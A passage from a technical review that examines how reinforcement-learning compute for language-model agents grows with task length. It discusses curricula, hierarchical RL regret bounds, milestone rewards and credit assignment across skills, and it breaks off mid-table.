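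The team trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, on chains of one to five problems. It trained for 200 steps at each length, using 200 chains and 16 attempts per chain, and carried the best version of the model forward to the next length. Three baselines used the same total training compute. One trained only on single problems, another on a random mix of all five lengths, and the third only on chains of five. The table gives the percentage of test chains that each model solved.

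| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, while single-problem training barely changed it. The curriculum also helped a little on chains longer than those used in training. The curriculum model solved 2.2% of eight-problem chains, while the original model solved none. When the team allowed 128 attempts per chain, the curriculum model still solved more of the six- to eight-problem chains than the original did. This suggests that it had learned something new, and wasn't just producing the same solutions more often.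 *R-Horizon*, which also chains problems together, found that training on chains beat training on single problems too.

These results support the curriculum, but they don't show how the compute it needs grows with task length, because the experiment fixed the compute and measured accuracy. Tasks of five problems are also too short for the exponential penalty on direct training to be severe. With a starting success rate of 3.6%, up to 44% of the groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, so direct training still had some successes to learn from. The earlier abstract of *h1* said that a curriculum "achieves" an exponential improvement, but the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, says that it "could achieve" one.

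The random mix's result is harder to explain. According to the proof, the mix should learn about H times more slowly than a curriculum, because only one update in H trains the step that the model is ready to learn. At five problems, progress should have been slow, but accuracy on two-problem chains instead fell from 35% to 13%, so something other than scarce rewards must have gone wrong.

Mixing lengths worked well elsewhere. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on the most complex ones. Training only on those gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mix of 15 levels of complexity gave 96.2%. A mix that stopped at level 10 still reached 91.6% on level 15, which suggests that skills learned on shorter tasks can carry over to longer ones much more easily than *h1*'s separate parameters allow. (Training on only very simple examples failed,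 however.)

*h1* repeated the curriculum on two other models, without the full set of baselines. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on four-problem chains rose from 1.3% to 6.7% after training on chains of up to three. The larger Qwen-2.5-7B, tested on chains of harder problems, improved from 26.0% to 31.4%. Ordinary training on single problems had already raised its accuracy to 29.0%, so the curriculum added only 2.4 percentage points.

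### How much could fresh contexts recover?

The model that trained only on single problems solved 86.8% of them. If the five problems in a chain were independent and equally easy, it would solve the whole chain this often:

0.868⁵ ≈ 0.49

It actually solved 3.9%. Compounding errors explain the fall from 87% to 49%, but not the further drop of 45 percentage points. *h1* attributes that drop to the depth-specific reliability σ and takes it as evidence that training on single problems is not enough.

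Splitting the chain might close some of the gap without any training on chains. A program could give the model one problem, read its answer, and insert that number into the next problem, using a fresh context for each. If the model then solved each problem as often as it solves a single one, it would solve 49% of five-problem chains, five times as many as the curriculum model solves in one context.

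An exact handoff would clearly prevent some of the errors. In one example from the paper, the untrained model correctly works out that a customer paid $20. The next problem uses that 20 as a number of gallons of root beer. An exact handoff would have supplied it, but the model divides it by four and starts from 5 gallons. It later confuses other values and ends with −20 instead of 25.

But the same response contains errors that a handoff might not prevent. For example, the model subtracts three party guests from the gallons of root beer when it should divide the root beer among the people. Inserting new numbers can also make a problem harder than the original, so the 86.8% may overstate accuracy on the later problems even in a fresh context. The response limit might matter too, because it was 768 tokens for one problem and 1,536 for five, which left the model much less room per problem on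 long chains.

The experiment can't separate these causes, because every model had the entire chain in one context and σ combines all the causes. A simple way to measure the recoverable part would be to run the single-problem model on each link separately, with a program passing the answers along. Another run with the original contexts but correct intermediate answers would show how much of the improvement came from the handoffs and how much from the shorter contexts.

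Sinha and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of context. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole sequence within 15 turns. The team then edited the history to vary how many errors it contained. Most models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone hurt them. They made more errors when the history contained more.

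Removing the earlier history made the models less likely to repeat past mistakes. This is direct evidence that a fresh context can raise accuracy per step, and so reduce N(T) as well as the compute per rollout. However, the benefit may be smaller for newer models. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, and reasoning models, which work through each turn before answering, were not affected by earlier errors. The model in *h1* is small and has neither advantage, so it would probably gain more from fresh contexts than a current agent would.

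Errors would still compound even if every handoff were perfect. At 86.8% per problem, the model would solve about 6% of the 20-problem chains and about 0.08% of the 50-problem chains. Removing σ makes the curve less steep, but it stays exponential unless training or checking makes the individual steps more reliable as tasks get longer.

GSM8K chains are also unusually easy to split, because the prompt already separates the problems and each problem uses only a single number from the one before it. The parts of the web application, however, depend on one another in ways that a short note might not cover.

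### Replacing long examples with short ones

Long tasks take a lot of work to build and a lot of compute to learn from, so *h1* also tested whether a curriculum could use fewer of them. The baseline had 100 examples at each length from one to four problems. Three alternatives kept the total at 400 but used more short examples and fewer long ones, with as few as 25 four-problem examples. Training on each version continued at every length until accuracy stopped improving.

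Accuracy on four-problem chains was 16.6% for the baseline and between 15.0% and 16.1% for the three alternatives. On three-problem chains, one alternative slightly beat the baseline's 37.8%, but the other two reached only 33.7%. All three alternatives used 24% to 32% more training tokens than the baseline.

A separate experiment, in which a small model learned multiplication from worked examples, showed the same trade-off. A developer can reach a given accuracy with either more long examples or more training. Short tasks therefore reduced the number of long examples needed in this experiment but increased the amount of compute.

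## Theorems on hierarchical reinforcement learning

In the *h1* theorem, a single model always works through the whole task. Hierarchical reinforcement learning explicitly divides the task into subtasks, which a higher level chooses and a lower level carries out. Its theorems prove savings over flat (non-hierarchical) learning, but much of the saving comes from starting with trained subtask policies whose training isn't counted, or from reusing in one part of a task what the agent learned in another.

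### States, actions and options

The theory models a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state and may earn a reward. The new state can be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

An option is an action that lasts several steps. It consists of the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. If the agent chooses among options instead of single actions, its problem becomes a semi-Markov decision process, in which many steps can pass between decisions.

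Suppose four rooms form a two-by-two block, each with 100 squares and doors to its neighbours. An agent must reach a goal in the room diagonally opposite, and each of the three rooms on its route takes 15 moves. A flat agent chooses among four directions 45 times, which gives about 10²⁷ possible sequences. An agent with five options, one for reaching the door on each side of a room and one for reaching the goal, makes only three decisions, which gives 125 possible sequences.

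These numbers overstate the advantage, because a flat algorithm doesn't have to try every sequence. Many routes pass through the same square, and what the agent learns there applies to all of them, so it has only 400 squares to learn about, however many routes there are. This is why cost in most of the theorems below grows as a power of task length rather than exponentially.

### When the subtask policies already exist

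The simplest theorems assume that the options come fully trained. These theorems are about regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. Regret usually grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so an algorithm with half the regret reaches the same average loss in a quarter of the attempts.

Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, compare these upper bounds:

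flat regret: H × √(S × A × K × H)

regret with trained options: H × √(S × O × K × m)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and K the number of attempts. O is the number of options, and m is how many of them the agent uses per attempt. In the four rooms, the second bound is 0.29 times the first, which corresponds to about a twelfth as many attempts.

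The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The second one also holds only after a very large number of attempts, about four quadrillion in this small example. The formulas are therefore useful for comparing growth rates, but not for predicting how many attempts an agent needs.

Whether the growth rate changes depends on how the task gets longer. If each option still lasts 15 steps, the number of decisions grows in proportion to task length, and the saving stays a constant factor. If the options get longer and the agent still makes three decisions, the attempts needed grow with the square of task length instead of the cube. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Drappo, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) had already traced the benefit to the number of decisions, which is roughly task length divided by the average duration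 of an option. But these bounds leave out the compute needed to train the longer options.

Longer options can also make learning harder. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, studied an agent looking for a target on an open grid w squares wide. Each option moves in one direction for up to b squares and may stop after any of them. On large grids, the regret bound with options, divided by the bound without them, is at most about:

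(1 + 2b²/w) × √(2/(b + 1))

On a grid 400 squares wide, this is 0.62 for options of up to 7 squares, but 1.99 for options of up to 40. In the experiments, regret likewise fell as options got longer, then rose until it was higher than with single moves.

Long options can carry the agent past its target. If every option moved exactly b squares, an agent next to the target might have no way to stop on it. Fruit and Lazaric found no value of b at which these fixed-length options met their condition for a saving.

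A set of options can also exclude the best policy. Fruit and Lazaric's bound includes a term for the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to the amount of training. If the best policy built from options earns 1% less than the best flat policy, the agent keeps losing that 1% however long it trains. The reward a flat learner loses while learning grows only with the square root of the amount of training, so flat learning eventually earns more in total.

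Adding options reduces this risk but makes choosing among them harder. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every possible sequence of actions has its own option and hierarchical learning becomes less efficient than flat learning. With four directions and 15 steps, there would be about a billion options.

### When the agent must also learn the subtasks

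Training an agent from scratch requires learning both levels. In the 2023 paper by Drappo and colleagues, the agent first learns each option separately, then keeps the options fixed while it learns to choose among them.

The regret bound for this method grows as the number of attempts to the power of two thirds, compared with one half for flat learning. The ratio of this bound to the flat bound therefore grows tenfold between the first attempt and the millionth. This method's bound can still be lower for some tasks and numbers of attempts, but the flat bound is eventually lower as attempts increase.

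The proof also assumes that the best policy for each subtask matches the best policy for the whole task during that subtask. The missing database column in the web application is an example of how this can fail.

In the 2024 paper, Drappo and colleagues alternate between the levels instead. The agent improves its choice of options while their policies stay fixed, then improves the policies while the choice stays fixed. Each round has twice as many attempts as the one before. The regret bound adds the costs of the two levels, where k is the maximum length of an option:

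C₁ × H × √(S × O × K × m) + C₂ × k × √(O × S × A × K × k)

C₁ and C₂ are concentrability coefficients, which measure how much the states the agent practises in differ from those it would meet under a better policy. For example, an agent that learns to write login code using badly designed database tables may be poorly prepared for well-designed ones.

If both coefficients were 1, the bound for the four rooms would be 0.72 times the flat one. If both were 1.4, the advantage would be gone. If tasks got longer while the options stayed the same, the first term would grow as fast as flat regret, so the options would save at most a constant factor.

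### Learning both levels at once

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, point out that the 2024 paper does not try to limit the size of these coefficients. They prove bounds without these coefficients on the number of attempts an algorithm needs before it can stop and return a policy that, with high probability, is within a chosen error of the best one.

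Their algorithm uses the fact that the moves within a subtask determine where it ends. The rooms in their example all follow the same rules, so the algorithm keeps a single table of what each move does at each position in a room, and updates it with data from every room. It also receives a map of how the rooms connect. Each attempt then has the following steps:

1. The algorithm uses the table to find a promising policy for each subtask. Where data are scarce, it assumes the best outcome that is still plausible, so the agent tries moves it knows little about.
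2. It calculates where each of these policies would end up, which avoids having to learn the result of every subtask in every room by trial.
3. It plans a sequence of subtasks, again assuming the best plausible outcomes.
4. The agent carries out the plan, and the algorithm adds the results to the table. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

The subtask policies change throughout training, so the high-level problem changes too. The proof therefore needs two conditions to ensure that progress on the subtasks is also progress on the whole task:

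difference in end states ≤ 2 × shortfall in subtask score

difference in whole-task reward ≤ shortfall in subtask score

The first condition means a subtask policy with a nearly perfect score must end in nearly the same states as the best policy, with nearly the same probabilities. The second means it must also collect nearly the same whole-task reward along the way.

These conditions are easy to break. If one door earns a subtask score of 1 and another earns 0.99, a policy can score almost perfectly and still enter the wrong room. The conditions can also fail when even the best policy reaches a door only some of the time, because another policy might do almost as well but wander off whenever the door becomes unreachable. In all the examples that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy the conditions, the best policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state.

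Software subtasks rarely have a single correct end state, since many versions of the login code can pass the same tests. The conditions would hold only if the tests checked everything that later work depends on.

### What the bounds imply about task length

Suppose a task has m subtasks of k steps each, so its total length is H = m × k. It has R high-level states, such as rooms, and S states in total, so each room has S/R. In the sparse-reward case, where the reward for a whole attempt adds up to at most 1, the hierarchical algorithm needs on the order of this many attempts, where ε is the permitted error:

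(S/R) × A × m² × k² / ε² = (S/R) × A × H² / ε²

In the general case, the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, and the bound becomes:

(S/R) × A × m⁴ × k⁶ / ε² = (S/R) × A × H⁴ × k² / ε²

The next table compares these with the bounds for a flat algorithm of the same design.

| | Flat | Hierarchical | Hierarchical ÷ flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | S × A × H² / ε² | (S/R) × A × H² / ε² | 1/R |
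| General case | S × A × H⁴ / ε² | (S/R) × A × H⁴ × k² / ε² | k²/R |

With 100 high-level states, the hierarchical bound is 100 times lower in the sparse-reward case. In the general case, the two bounds are equal if each subtask takes 10 steps, and the hierarchical bound is four times higher if each takes 20. The number of high-level steps cancels out of both comparisons.

Both sparse-reward bounds grow with the square of the total task length, so splitting the task does not by itself improve the growth rate. Splitting can improve it if longer tasks also have more high-level states. The next table shows how the sparse-reward bounds grow when the number of subtasks doubles and the length of each subtask stays the same.

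| Number of high-level states | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Doubles, as in a row of rooms | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| Quadruples, as in a square maze | 16-fold | 4-fold |

The advantage in the last two rows comes from reuse. The flat algorithm has to learn how moves work in each new room, while the hierarchical one already has a table that covers all the rooms. But an algorithm can share knowledge between rooms without following a hierarchical policy. Jonsson and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Wen and colleagues in which the algorithm doesn't learn such a policy, yet the size of one subtask's state space still replaces that of the whole task.

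Language models use the same weights in every situation, so a flat agent that learns to fix an import error in one project doesn't have to learn it again in the next. It may therefore already have much of the advantage that the hierarchical algorithm has in the theorem.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

These are upper bounds on the number of attempts an algorithm needs. It may need far fewer, so a gap between two upper bounds does not prove a gap in practice. The bounds also leave out constants. In the sparse-reward proofs, the constant is 576 for the flat algorithm and 4,665,600 for the hierarchical one, which is 8,100 times larger. If we include the constants, the hierarchical guarantee is better only with more than about 8,100 high-level states, at least when the required confidence is very high, which is the case the paper compares.

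The hierarchical algorithm did better in experiments than these constants suggest. Jonsson and colleagues tested both algorithms in square mazes of up to 18 × 18 rooms, each room containing nine squares, after removing some of the constants from the hierarchical algorithm. When the maze's width doubled, the hierarchical algorithm needed about twice as many attempts before it could stop, while the flat one needed at least four times as many. The flat algorithm became too slow to run at 11 × 11 rooms, so its results for larger mazes are estimates.

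This is a difference in growth rate, but it comes from mazes where every room works the same way. In a maze with 25 rooms, the flat algorithm explored all the rooms evenly until it found the goal. The hierarchical one explored the first room thoroughly and then went to the goal more directly, as the reuse explanation predicts. The agents differed less in how quickly they learned to perform well. In the harder of the mazes with 9 or 16 rooms, the flat agent took almost twice as long to approach the best policy.

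The bounds are on the number of attempts, and longer tasks take more steps per attempt. In the sparse-reward case, the total number of steps therefore grows with the cube of task length. The bounds also leave out the computation needed to plan between attempts, which made some runs take several days.

Another limitation is that the hierarchical algorithm searches for the best policy within its hierarchy, which may be worse than the best flat policy. In the formal version of the maze, every subtask lasts exactly k steps. If k is 15 and the agent reaches a door after five steps, it has to wait for the other ten, while a flat agent could use them to collect more reward. A hierarchical algorithm might therefore need fewer attempts partly because it has an easier target.

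### A conflict with an earlier lower bound

Jonsson and colleagues report that their upper bounds are inconsistent with a lower bound for hierarchical learning that Robert and colleagues published in 2023. A lower bound is a number of attempts that no algorithm can improve on, so the two results can't both be right about the same setting.

Jonsson and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to their proof's assumption that moves work the same way in every subtask, which the earlier proof does not make. They believe the rest arises because the earlier bound applies to algorithms that must try whole subtasks to learn their results, while their own algorithm calculates these results from its table of single moves.

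This explanation is plausible, but other researchers still rely on the earlier work. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes its formula for the resources hierarchical learning requires from Robert and colleagues. If Jonsson and colleagues are right about the difference, the earlier setting also seems closer to language-model agents, because an orchestrator can't calculate from a table what a subagent will produce. It has to assign the work and observe the result.

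### Flat learning that needs no extra attempts

Better flat algorithms also weaken the case for splitting. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must grow as a power of task length, even when the numbers of states and actions stay fixed. Later work refuted this with algorithms whose number of attempts grows only as a power of the logarithm of length. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then found an algorithm whose number of attempts doesn't depend on length.

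This is possible because longer attempts provide more data. In an attempt of 40,000 moves through the four rooms, the agent averages 100 moves per square. Total practice still grows in proportion to task length, because each attempt takes more steps. The result also assumes that the rules stay the same throughout the attempt and that the total reward is at most 1.

The algorithm is not practical, because its bound on the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions, the bound is already on the order of ten trillion attempts, even under generous assumptions about the constants. If the agent can start from any state, the bound grows only with the sixth power of the number of states and is still independent of task length.

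Li and colleagues also describe an earlier flat algorithm with a much more useful bound. When the permitted error ε is small, it needs on the order of S × A / ε² attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. The hierarchical algorithm's bound with sparse rewards is (S/R) × A × H² / ε². With 100 rooms (R) and 200 steps (H), the hierarchical bound is 400 times the flat one.

So Jonsson and colleagues prove a 100-fold advantage over a flat algorithm of the same design, not over the best flat algorithms. A hierarchical version of the better algorithm might still benefit from reuse between rooms, but their theorem doesn't establish that.

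### Why these results do not carry over to language models

Li and colleagues' results depend on the agent returning to the same states. A language model bases each action on everything in its context, so its state is the entire history. That history gets longer with every action, so no state repeats within an attempt. The number of possible histories also multiplies with every action.

The appendix of *Bilinear Classes* (2021) analyses a task in which each of two actions leads to a new state, so the states form a branching tree. After 50 levels the tree has about a quadrillion states, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the task's length. Language models can avoid this worst case because they respond similarly to similar histories, but theorems that treat every state as unrelated can't be used to predict how much this helps.

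In such a tree, frequent rewards can matter more than a hierarchy. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers a task with one correct sequence of actions, in which the agent earns a reward at regular intervals as long as it has followed it. With two possible actions and a reward every 10 steps, a 100-step task takes at least 511,000 steps of practice in the worst case. Doubling the task length raises this minimum to about 2 million steps. If the only reward in the 100-step task came at step 100, the minimum would be about 6 × 10³¹ steps.

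The growth is therefore exponential in the distance between rewards but only quadratic in total length. The paper analyses an algorithm that comes within a factor of about 20 of the minimum when rewards are 10 steps apart. The agent needs only subtask rewards to get this benefit, not options or separately trained policies.

Fresh contexts might bring language models closer to the setting with few states. If every login subtask started from a short note in the same format, login subtasks from many different projects would have similar starting states, and practice on one would help more with the others. But if the note left out how the tables store passwords, the result of the agent's next action would depend on something missing from its state, which would violate the basic assumption of a Markov decision process.

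## Experiments comparing flat and decomposed training

Most experiments train flat and decomposed agents for the same number of updates and compare their scores. This can show that dividing a task helps, but not how much extra compute the lower-scoring agent would need to catch up.

*Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) varied the horizon of a toy task based on handwritten digits. The horizon is roughly how far ahead an action's consequences count. Changing it mostly affected the coefficient, not the exponent, of the power law linking training compute to the best model size. All the agents were flat, so the experiment did not compare flat and decomposed training. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay on whether a task's horizon determines how much training it needs, calls the empirical evidence inconclusive. It argues that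 even world-class teams have probably published wrong exponents, and that curricula and transfer from other tasks reduce the training needed so much that a simple formula can't estimate it well.

### The same rules with more actions

To vary only task length, Kim and colleagues used Sudoku, web navigation, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which sliding cars block one another. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the paper, they lengthened the Sudoku task by leaving more cells empty. An emptier grid has fewer clues, so it may also be harder to reason about, unless the choice of grids prevents this. The team did most of the work with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and checked it on a 4-billion-parameter model and closed models such as GPT-5-mini.

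Training became unstable on long tasks and could collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rare successes and difficult credit assignment, the two problems described in the first section.

Training became more stable and results improved after the team made two changes, letting the agent use macro actions, which bundle several steps into one, and breaking the overall goal into subgoals. According to labindex, the model eventually collapsed when the team artificially lengthened the horizon again during training. This suggests that the number of decisions causes trouble even for a model that has already learned much of the task. But lengthening tasks during training isn't always harmful, since the curriculum in *h1* also did this and improved accuracy.

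If training collapses, running it for longer doesn't help. At task lengths where this happens without macro actions, using them therefore does more than reduce compute by a fixed percentage. But macro actions might only raise the task length at which training collapses. For example, if training fails beyond 30 decisions and each macro action covers three steps, the limit would rise from 30 steps to 90, and training would still fail on a 200-step task.

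The effect on the number of attempts depends on how reliable the macro actions are. Suppose the agent gets 95% of its decisions right and one error ruins the task:

| Task length in steps | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success, single steps | 22 | 471 |
| Attempts per success, three-step macro actions with 95% accuracy | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Attempts per success, three-step macro actions with 86% accuracy | 22 | 471 |

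In the middle row, the number of attempts still grows exponentially, but much more slowly. The last row assumes the agent is no better at choosing three steps together than one by one, since 0.95³ is about 0.86. Bundling then leaves the success rate unchanged, but it could still help with credit assignment because each rollout has fewer decisions to assess.

The agent also has to learn which steps belong together. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning does not produce useful bundles of steps when the agent can freely choose their length, and that the hard part is learning where each bundle should end. Its method, which uses skills to guide this choice, reached the strongest baseline's final score in 26.6% of the training steps and reduced the number of decisions the model made by 7% to 79%. The saving in compute could therefore be larger than the saving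 in training steps, if the guidance takes little compute.

### Transfer to longer tasks

Kim and colleagues found that training transferred to longer tasks. If this transfer worked at any length, the compute needed for training would hardly depend on task length, because a developer could train an agent on short tasks and use it on long ones.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* gives a reason for caution, because its model learned four-step workflows but mostly failed at longer ones. Even when the researchers supplied a correct history up to each decision, the model's accuracy after the fourth stage was only 68.8% in eight-step tasks and 50.4% in sixteen-step tasks, so errors early in the workflow can't explain the failures. At 68.8% accuracy, four decisions would all be right 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. At 50.4%, twelve decisions would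 almost never all be right.

Transfer probably depends on how much later steps resemble earlier ones. Filling the fortieth cell of a Sudoku grid involves the same rules as filling the fourth. In the workflows, material accumulates as the agent works, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this material from the effect of the number of steps. The web application from the earlier sections is more like the workflows, since password reset depends on tables and login code created during the project.

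In the same paper, separate models trained on each length did better. But the paper warns against using the results to rank how much data each length needs. 800 example actions make up 200 four-step workflows but only 50 sixteen-step ones, so a comparison across lengths can hold constant either the number of actions or the number of complete tasks, but not both.

### Learning from a billion recorded moves

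*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data can overcome the difficulty of long tasks. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded attempts. Scripted controllers generated up to a billion recorded moves for each of four simulated robotics tasks. A robot arm rearranges eight cubes in one task and presses buttons to solve a light puzzle in two others. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze.

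The team made learning easy in other respects. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings covered the behaviour needed to solve the tasks. Failures were therefore unlikely to come from poor vision or a lack of useful examples.

Four standard flat methods learned from datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion moves. None solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Their scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. On easier versions with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the same methods generally improved with more data.

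More compute did not fix this either. The team used one of the strongest flat methods to train models up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, for eight days. These models did better on some tasks but did not master them. Training with the same method for five times as many steps helped in the maze but not significantly elsewhere. When a method levels off below the target score, multiplying its compute by any constant factor in the tested range does not bring it up to that score.

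Park and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is that errors accumulate in the value function, which many of these methods learn in order to estimate how well the agent will do from each state. They train each estimate to match the estimate for the next state, so errors build up from the end of the task back to the start. The second is that the policy must pick an action based on the current state and a distant goal, and the right choice becomes more complicated as the goal gets further away.

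To study errors in the value function, the team built a simulated combination lock, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A one-step learner trained each state's value estimate to match the next state's, while a 64-step learner looked 64 states ahead. As the lock got longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, and larger networks or different settings helped little.

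This resembles a difference in growth rate, but the experiment measured performance, not the compute needed to reach a target. The structure of the 64-step method also suggests a limit, because looking a fixed distance ahead shortens the chain of estimates only by a constant factor. At 4,096 states, estimates pass through 4,096 links in the one-step learner and 64 in the 64-step learner. At 8,192 states, both chains would double in length, to 8,192 and 128 links. If the distance grew with the square root of task length, the chain would get only 1.4 times longer each time the task length doubled. But the method assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over that distance, which is less likely over longer stretches.

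Looking several steps ahead improved results on many of the robotics tasks without changing the size of the network. A two-level policy, which first chooses a nearby subgoal and then the actions to reach it, helped on a different set of tasks, and without one it was hard to score above zero on the task with eight cubes. Only the team's own method, SHARSA, which combines both techniques, and a variant of it made substantial progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered them all. Park and colleagues say that using two levels reduces the buildup of errors but doesn't solve it, and they call for simple methods with more levels.

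Language-model agents usually learn differently. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from the first section, compares complete rollouts with one another and does not use a chain of value estimates, so the results on value functions may matter less for these agents. Unlike Park's agents, they also have to generate their own successful rollouts, which makes rollouts a major part of the training compute.

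### Rewards for reaching milestones

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds subtask rewards to GRPO. In the resulting method, BEACON, one model still attempts the whole task in every rollout, so the experiments test the effect of dividing the reward without separate training for each part. The main tests use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object or finding two objects and putting them somewhere.

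BEACON changes how the training program calculates advantages:

1. A detector reads the simulation's responses and marks milestones, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it.
2. The program cuts the rollout into segments at these milestones.
3. Each action in a completed segment earns a reward that shrinks by 5% for every step between the action and the milestone. An action ten steps before the milestone gets about 60% of the full amount.
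4. The program compares each segment with the same segment in other rollouts that reached that milestone.
5. It adds the resulting segment advantage to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole task.

After 150 rounds of training with GRPO, 39% of rollouts reached at least one milestone but failed the task and received no reward. By the paper's measure, BEACON increased the share of rollouts that provided a useful signal from 23.7% to 82.0%.

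The next table shows success rates by the number of actions in the shortest solution. The last column divides GRPO's failure rate by BEACON's.

| Model and task length | GRPO | BEACON | Relative gain | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, up to 4 actions | 76.7% | 96.8% | 26% | 7.3-fold |
| 1.5B, 5 to 7 actions | 73.9% | 87.0% | 18% | 2.0-fold |
| 1.5B, more than 7 actions | 53.5% | 92.9% | 74% | 6.5-fold |
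| 7B, up to 4 actions | 84.1% | 95.1% | 13% | 3.2-fold |
| 7B, 5 to 7 actions | 79.7% | 94.9% | 19% | 4.0-fold |
| 7B, more than 7 actions | 64.7% | 90.0% | 39% | 3.5-fold |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the relative gains that milestones help more as tasks get longer. But short tasks leave little room for improvement, because GRPO already completes most of them. The reduction in failures shows no such trend. With the 7-billion-parameter model, BEACON cuts failures by a similar factor at every length. Neither the relative gains nor the reduction in failures measures compute.

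The length groups also differ in the kind of task. The longest group's scores are identical to those for tasks with two objects, for both models and every training method. The shortest group's scores match a fixed mix of two other task types, picking up an object and examining one under a lamp. So the table may be comparing types of task rather than lengths, which would explain why the smaller BEACON model did better on the longest tasks than on the medium ones. The longest group also seems to have been small, perhaps a tenth of the 128 evaluation tasks, and each method had only one training run.

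The learning curves come closer to measuring training compute. On all task lengths together, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 60% success after about 50 rounds with BEACON and 120 with GRPO. Each round had 128 rollouts, so BEACON needed about 6,400 rollouts and GRPO about 15,400, or 2.4 times as many. This ratio is for one success rate on one mix of tasks. Separate curves for each length could show whether the ratio grows with task length.

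Milestones did not remove the need for a whole-task reward. When the team kept only the segment advantages, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, below the 72.8% of ordinary GRPO, because the agent could earn segment rewards through actions that led to failure later. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, success fell only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still better than GRPO's 56.8%. Reaching a milestone is a better sign of final success on WebShop than on ALFWorld. Even in these short tasks, how much full-length practice the agent needs depends on how well the subtask rewards match the final goal.

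### Dividing credit among skills

A subtask can also be a skill that the agent uses throughout a task. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents RLDS, a method that divides each reward among a fixed list of skills. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the list includes finding the right objects, ordering the actions correctly and reasoning about the results.

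After each rollout, the model grades its own performance on every skill from 1 to 5 and names the step that decided the outcome for that skill. The program divides the reward in proportion to the grades, with a grade of 1 counting as zero:

skill's share = total reward × (grade − 1) ÷ sum of (grade − 1) over all skills

Suppose a group has two rollouts, each with a reward of 0.4. In the first, the agent gathers the right items but misreads the result, so it gets a 5 for gathering and a 1 for reasoning. The second rollout gets the opposite grades. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO gives both rollouts an advantage of zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. RLDS gives the first rollout 0.4 for gathering and 0 for reasoning, against a group average of 0.2 for each. Its advantages are therefore +0.2 for gathering and −0.2 for reasoning, and the program concentrates them around the steps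 that decided each grade.

The shares always add up to the original reward, so the model cannot raise its total by giving itself high grades. For the same reason, a rollout with zero reward has nothing to divide, and this part of RLDS does not help when every rollout in a group fails completely. BEACON can still reward a failed rollout for the milestones it reached. Separately, RLDS looks for successes by having the model critique its worst rollouts and retry them from the step it picks as the likely mistake.

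Terzolo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. These included FrozenLake, a small grid with hidden hazards; HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches; and DeepResearch, which requires long written answers with sources.

| Task | Average turns | GRPO, seconds per update | RLDS, seconds per update | Time ratio | Relative gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
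| HotpotQA | 5 | 69.5 | 157.0 | 2.3 | 1.9% ± 5.1% |
| DeepResearch | 8 | 163.4 | 267.9 | 1.6 | 0.7% ± 1.7% |
| FrozenLake | 10 | 49.8 | 119.0 | 2.4 | 11.7% ± 3.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 38 | 294.4 | 262.2 | 0.89 | 26.7% ± 4.8% |

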